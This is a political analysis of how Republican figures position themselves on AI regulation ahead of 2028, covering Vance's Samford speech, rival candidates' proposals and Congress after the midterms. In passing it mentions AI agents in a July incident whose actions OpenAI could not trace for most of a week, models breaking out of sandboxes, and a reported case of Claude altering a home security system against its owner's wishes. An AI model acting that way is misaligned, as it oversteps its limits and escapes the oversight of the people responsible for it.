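Even a real shift would not prove that Trump's AI policy caused it, since Democrats were gaining on many issues that autumn. A pollster would need to ask the same people in September and November which party they trusted on AI and on several other issues. If Democrats gained much more on AI than on issues such as foreign policy, AI was probably hurting Republicans by itself. If they gained about equally on everything, voters may just have been tired of the party in power.

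## Who is placed to set the party's position before 2028

The men who may run for president in 2028 disagree about whether AI mattered in the midterms, so the results did not settle the Republican position on it. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said that losing candidates had neglected voters' concerns about data centres and AI. *With an eye on 2028, Vance seeks to inherit Trump’s base*, a Reuters analysis in The Straits Times, also reports that Ted Cruz blamed the cost of living and JD Vance blamed the war with Iran. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had not commented.

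### How a party comes to hold a position

On an old issue such as abortion, a new politician inherits the party's position and risks his career if he leaves it. AI is too new for that. Somebody has to take a position first, and other Republicans copy it if it helps them or if they dare not disagree. Six things usually decide who gets copied:

- Presidential action. A president can act alone, and the rest of his party must then defend him or criticise him. Trump has this power until January 2029, though his successor could revoke his AI orders in a day.
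- Control of votes in Congress. Majority leaders choose which bills reach the floor, so they can spare their members an awkward vote. John Thune has said that "light touch" regulation will be needed eventually, while Mike Johnson prefers a voluntary framework, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), which summarises Politico. Democrats take this control from both men in January.
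- Donors. Neither side has a monopoly, since the technology investors and the Anthropic-funded network both spent heavily in 2026 and both backed Republicans.
- Conservative media. Sacks has the All-In podcast and Bannon has *War Room*. Other hosts care more about censorship. In Human Events' *RICH BARIS to JACK POSOBIEC*, Posobiec complains that OpenAI had banned the broadcaster Real America's Voice from ChatGPT, for which the company apologised, and predicts more censorship as Democrats return to power.
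- Primaries. Trump has the advantage here, as Thomas Massie's defeat in May showed. But Doug Fiefia won his Utah primary in June after the White House had opposed his AI bill.
- The convention platform. Delegates adopt it in the summer of 2028, and the nominee's allies usually write it, so nobody holds it yet.

The platform is the weakest of the six. In 2020 the party endorsed Trump's agenda instead of writing a new platform. Its 2024 platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI and to support "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Most Republicans could accept that wording, whatever they think about the risk of losing control of AI.

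### Vance on the defeat

On 4 November, the morning after the election, Vance posted 614 words on X about why Republicans had lost. The post, reprinted in the Indian Express' *US Midterm Elections 2026 Live Updates* (2026), does not mention AI. Vance wrote that Republican voters had turned out but that many had voted for Democrats. He cited an unnamed pollster who had asked these defectors what would bring them back. Nearly all gave one of four answers: end the war, focus on the cost of living, put America first, or change the relationship with Israel.

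If the pollster was right, few of the defectors left mainly because of AI, and Vance had no electoral reason to change his position on it. DeSantis drew a different lesson from the same defeat, but he was talking about what candidates had failed to discuss, which can annoy voters without making them switch parties.

Spiering (2026) reports in *Vance Fires the First Shot in the War for the ’28 Nomination* that the post angered some people around Trump, who saw it as an attack on the president. In a speech at Samford University on 1 December, Vance did not mention Iran and said voters had wanted Trump's agenda carried out faster. He and Trump had played golf in Florida the weekend before, for the first time since January. The day after the speech, Trump told reporters that Vance "did a very good job".

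### Did Vance concede anything at Samford?

Vance built the Samford speech around three lies that he said pervade politics, which he called labelling, rationalization and distraction. He placed AI under distraction, according to Talking Points Memo's *JD Vance Soft-Launches 2028 With a Gaslighting, Jesus-Inflected Speech*, a hostile commentary. He said that fears about foreign actors getting hold of the technology, and about AI replacing workers, "distract us from much more important questions about superintelligence", according to an AP report in The Straits Times, *Vance tells Republicans to ‘stop licking our wounds’ after losses*.

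Those questions were about values. Vance said the people who make almost all AI models are "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics", and that "the robot is trying to take away our right to free speech". He also told a story in which Claude, Anthropic's model, rewrote a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, a digest of other outlets' coverage, takes the story from Fox News.

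If the story is true, a model changed a device in a way its owner presumably did not want. Alignment researchers study more serious versions of that problem. Vance used it as an example of progressive bias, so in his telling the people who trained the model were at fault.

Vance then invoked Genesis, saying, "God gave dominion over this earth to man. Not a machine." He expected superintelligence to make people richer, provided they remembered that "man must be in control of the robots". According to The New Republic, he said the Trump administration had governed the technology on that principle, citing as evidence that censorship on social media was "at an all-time low". He asked Congress to pass protections for free speech, and predicted that without them the next Democratic president would preside over the worst censorship in American history.

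Vance's statement that man must stay in control implies that people might lose control and that this would be bad, but it concedes little else. He spoke of control as something people need only remember, but the difficulty in July was that OpenAI did not know for most of a week what its agents had done. The proof of control he offered was about social media, and the law he wanted was about speech. Vance would fear a model that obeyed a progressive engineer's every instruction, though such a model would be fully under control by the usual definition.

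Vance had conceded more before. In 2025 he admitted that he did not know whether the government could pause an AI that was getting out of hand, and in September 2026 he told companies that were building Frankenstein to stop. He had also called for human control before the defeat. Rocco's *VP Vance Calls for Human Control Over Lethal Weapons in AI Era* reports that in May he told Air Force Academy graduates that "Decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines", days after the pope had made a similar appeal. Such a rule governs which decisions commanders hand over to machines, but does not deal with a machine that takes control without being given it.

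The warning about "wage slaves" is a separate matter. Vance told the students that robots would not steal all their jobs but could create "extraordinary inequality of wealth", Cyprus Mail reported.

Vance's most useful point for the other side is his belief that God set man above the rest of creation. Religious opponents of superintelligence, such as Brendan Steinhauser, start from the same belief. If Vance ever wants to support mandatory testing, he can say that dominion over creation requires it, though he has not said so yet.

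His free-speech law would also be awkward for Sacks. Officials would have to judge whether a model's answers were politically fair, and they could use that power to pressure companies in the way Sacks fears. The companies might challenge the law under the First Amendment, which protects private speakers from the government.

### The possible candidates

Vance had promised to decide after the midterms whether to run in 2028, according to *JD Vance the day-after dove* (Croucher, 2026), but by 1 December he had not said whether he would. Trump had endorsed nobody by early November, when Reuters still described Cruz, DeSantis and Rubio as possible contenders. There is no sign that Josh Hawley or Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, has announced a campaign.

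| Possible candidate | What he has proposed | Does it bind developers of frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| Vance | A law protecting free speech from AI; human control of lethal decisions | Perhaps, but only on speech |
| Hawley | Mandatory federal testing; liability for reckless design | Yes |
| DeSantis | A state AI bill of rights, mainly for consumers and families | Hardly |
| Cruz | A ban on enforcing state AI laws | No; it would have removed state duties |
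| Cox | Limits on AI in the name of protecting workers | Not clearly |
| Rubio | No known proposal | No |

Only Hawley has proposed rules aimed at loss of control. DeSantis's bill, even if enacted in full, would not have changed OpenAI's July tests, though he is often grouped with Hawley because both opposed preemption. DeSantis also leaves the governor's office in January, so he will no longer have a legislature to press.

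In February 2026 Politico described Hawley, DeSantis and Cox as three quite different Republicans who all wanted to restrain AI. AlterNet's *Trump’s MAGA successor 'handcuffed' by increasingly 'problematic' policy* relays the article, in which a former White House official says that Vance "can't say a word" while Hawley can spend three years railing against AI. The official was wrong that Vance couldn't speak about AI, since he has gone on to talk about Frankenstein, wage slaves and robots that censor people. But he has not asked for any restriction on frontier models that Trump opposes, so he still seems to be constrained on policy.

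Hawley can say what he likes because he does not work for Trump, but this also means he does not share in Trump's popularity with primary voters. Jason Roe, a Republican strategist, told Politico that politicians who take up AI will probably "reach beyond their base". That helps in a general election, but a candidate has to win the primary first.

### Miller in place of Wiles

Susie Wiles had been the most senior official pressing Trump for more scrutiny of AI models. As chief of staff, she decided much of what reached the president, and she used the position to keep the subject in front of him. Her successor, Stephen Miller, has no clear record on catastrophic AI risk. Reuters took his appointment as a sign that the White House would double down on some of Trump's more hardline policies, but we can infer little from that about AI risk, on which Trump's officials disagree.

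Oversight continued after Miller arrived. On 3 December, almost four weeks later, officials settled dates with the companies that had signed the September accord, though they may only have been continuing work already under way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked with Wiles, is still in office and sits on the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump created in October.

Wiles's absence could matter most the next time someone tries to block an order with a phone call, as Sacks did in May. She failed to stop him, but she and Bessent got a similar order signed 12 days later. Nobody knows whether Miller would make the same effort. In Trump's political operation, Wiles may still have some say over which Republicans he helps.

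### What changes in the minority

Until now, Republican leaders could spare their members a vote on frontier AI by not scheduling one. When the new Congress begins on 3 January, Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor, and Republicans will have to vote for or against them publicly.

Hawley loses his subcommittee chair and can no longer call hearings such as the one on 30 September. But his testing bill may do better. The Senate never voted on it under Thune, but its co-sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, is now in the majority. Politico reported that Democrats praised Hawley's remarks at the hearing and that he could help write legislation whichever party won. Cruz also loses his position as chair of the Commerce Committee and can no longer decide what it considers.

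Republican senators can still block most bills, because Democrats need four of them to end a filibuster and 11 to override a veto. A Republican who fears Trump but worries about AI might vote for a bill he expects Trump to veto. The law would stay the same and he could tell voters he had supported the bill, though Trump could still punish him for the vote.

Minority parties also tend to unite against whatever the majority proposes. Vance has said the administration will work with Democrats where it judges them serious about helping working people. On 30 November he met Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect who wants a federal agency able to shut down AI laboratories. After months of personal attacks, the two had a conversation that AP calls "polite", though nothing suggests that they discussed AI.

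### When Democrats propose the ban

In September Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their pause and ban as the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Casar promoted it again on 30 November, the day Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an outline for legislation. Casar wrote that "laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams.

The bill could make the cause harder for Republicans to support. Voters who take cues from politicians they trust may also turn against an idea they associate with politicians they dislike. In September, 63% of Republicans supported the pause and ban, but that share might be much smaller after a year of hearing the proposal called the Sanders bill. Vance has already linked Democrats with AI censorship, and Sacks says Democrats would build a surveillance state.

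It could also help Hawley, because a bill that makes companies submit to tests looks moderate next to a permanent ban, and he can present it as the conservative alternative. Speaking at the same assembly as Sanders did Bannon no obvious harm. But the comparison helps Hawley only if Republicans are choosing between kinds of regulation. A senator who opposes all regulation can vote against both bills and call them both socialist.

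In his outline, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators placed inside the companies. He also suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. The assessments would cover models still in the laboratory, which the release ban in Hawley's bill would not. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first.

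Amodei's proposals are close to what a worried but hawkish Republican might want, but Republicans have reasons to suspect him. Vance had called requests like his a Trojan horse, and people who want strict rules now say something similar. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of the proposals but pointed out that Anthropic's lobbyists had supported only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. If Anthropic now lobbies for the stronger rules Amodei described, Republicans will have one less reason to suspect him.

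### Three paths to 2028

Companies that signed the accord are to hire auditors by 31 December, and the Force's report is due about 1 February 2027. The table lists possible signs of each path. The vote thresholds assume that all 56 Senate Democrats support the bill.

| Date | Trump's line holds | The populists prevail | Oversight as security or free speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 February 2027: the Force's report | It recommends voluntary measures only | It recommends government approval before release | It recommends compulsory review of models that can hack, or rules on political bias |
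| From 3 January 2027: first Senate votes on frontier AI | Fewer than four Republicans support any binding bill | At least 11 support mandatory testing for loss of control | At least four support a bill limited to hacking, weapons or speech |
| Early March 2027: Utah's legislative session ends | Fiefia's frontier-model bill fails again | It passes despite White House opposition | The White House negotiates a narrower version |
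| Probably the first half of 2027: campaign launches | Leading candidates promise no new rules | A leading candidate promises binding limits | Leading candidates promise to keep AI secure or unbiased |
| Summer 2028: the platform | It praises growth and opposes regulation | It calls for mandatory testing or a ban | It repeats the free-speech wording of 2024 and adds a duty to match |

Trump's position will probably hold through 2027. He keeps the veto, he can endorse a rival to anyone who crosses him, and Vance needs his support more than he needs a new AI policy. But the position depends heavily on Trump himself, and his possible successors will have less reason to defend it once he cannot punish them. None of them has repeated his claim that the danger is a hoax with nearly as much enthusiasm, and Vance has said the risks are real.

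For the populists to prevail, Hawley needs more Republican senators to support him, and few were with him at his September hearing. An AI-enabled cyberattack that cut off a city's water would help him win them over, because senators who now cite competition with China would have to explain why they had opposed testing. Without such an attack, the populists would need a candidate who could win a primary by campaigning on AI, and so far voters have ranked it well below prices as a concern.

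Oversight framed as a matter of security or free speech requires the least compromise from everybody. Trump has already signed an order on hacking tests and an accord on internal controls, so a candidate could turn either into law and claim to be finishing Trump's work. But the two framings have different sponsors. Bessent worries about attacks on banks, while Vance told his Samford audience that fear of foreign actors was a distraction. That same day, lawmakers were questioning Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose job Vance had helped to save, about risks to national security.

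The two versions would also differ in how well they guard against loss of control. Tests for hacking would detect some of the abilities that OpenAI's agents used in July. If Congress extended those tests to models still in the laboratory, officials might notice a problem before the victim did. A test for political bias would not help, because a model can answer political questions fairly and still break out of its sandbox.
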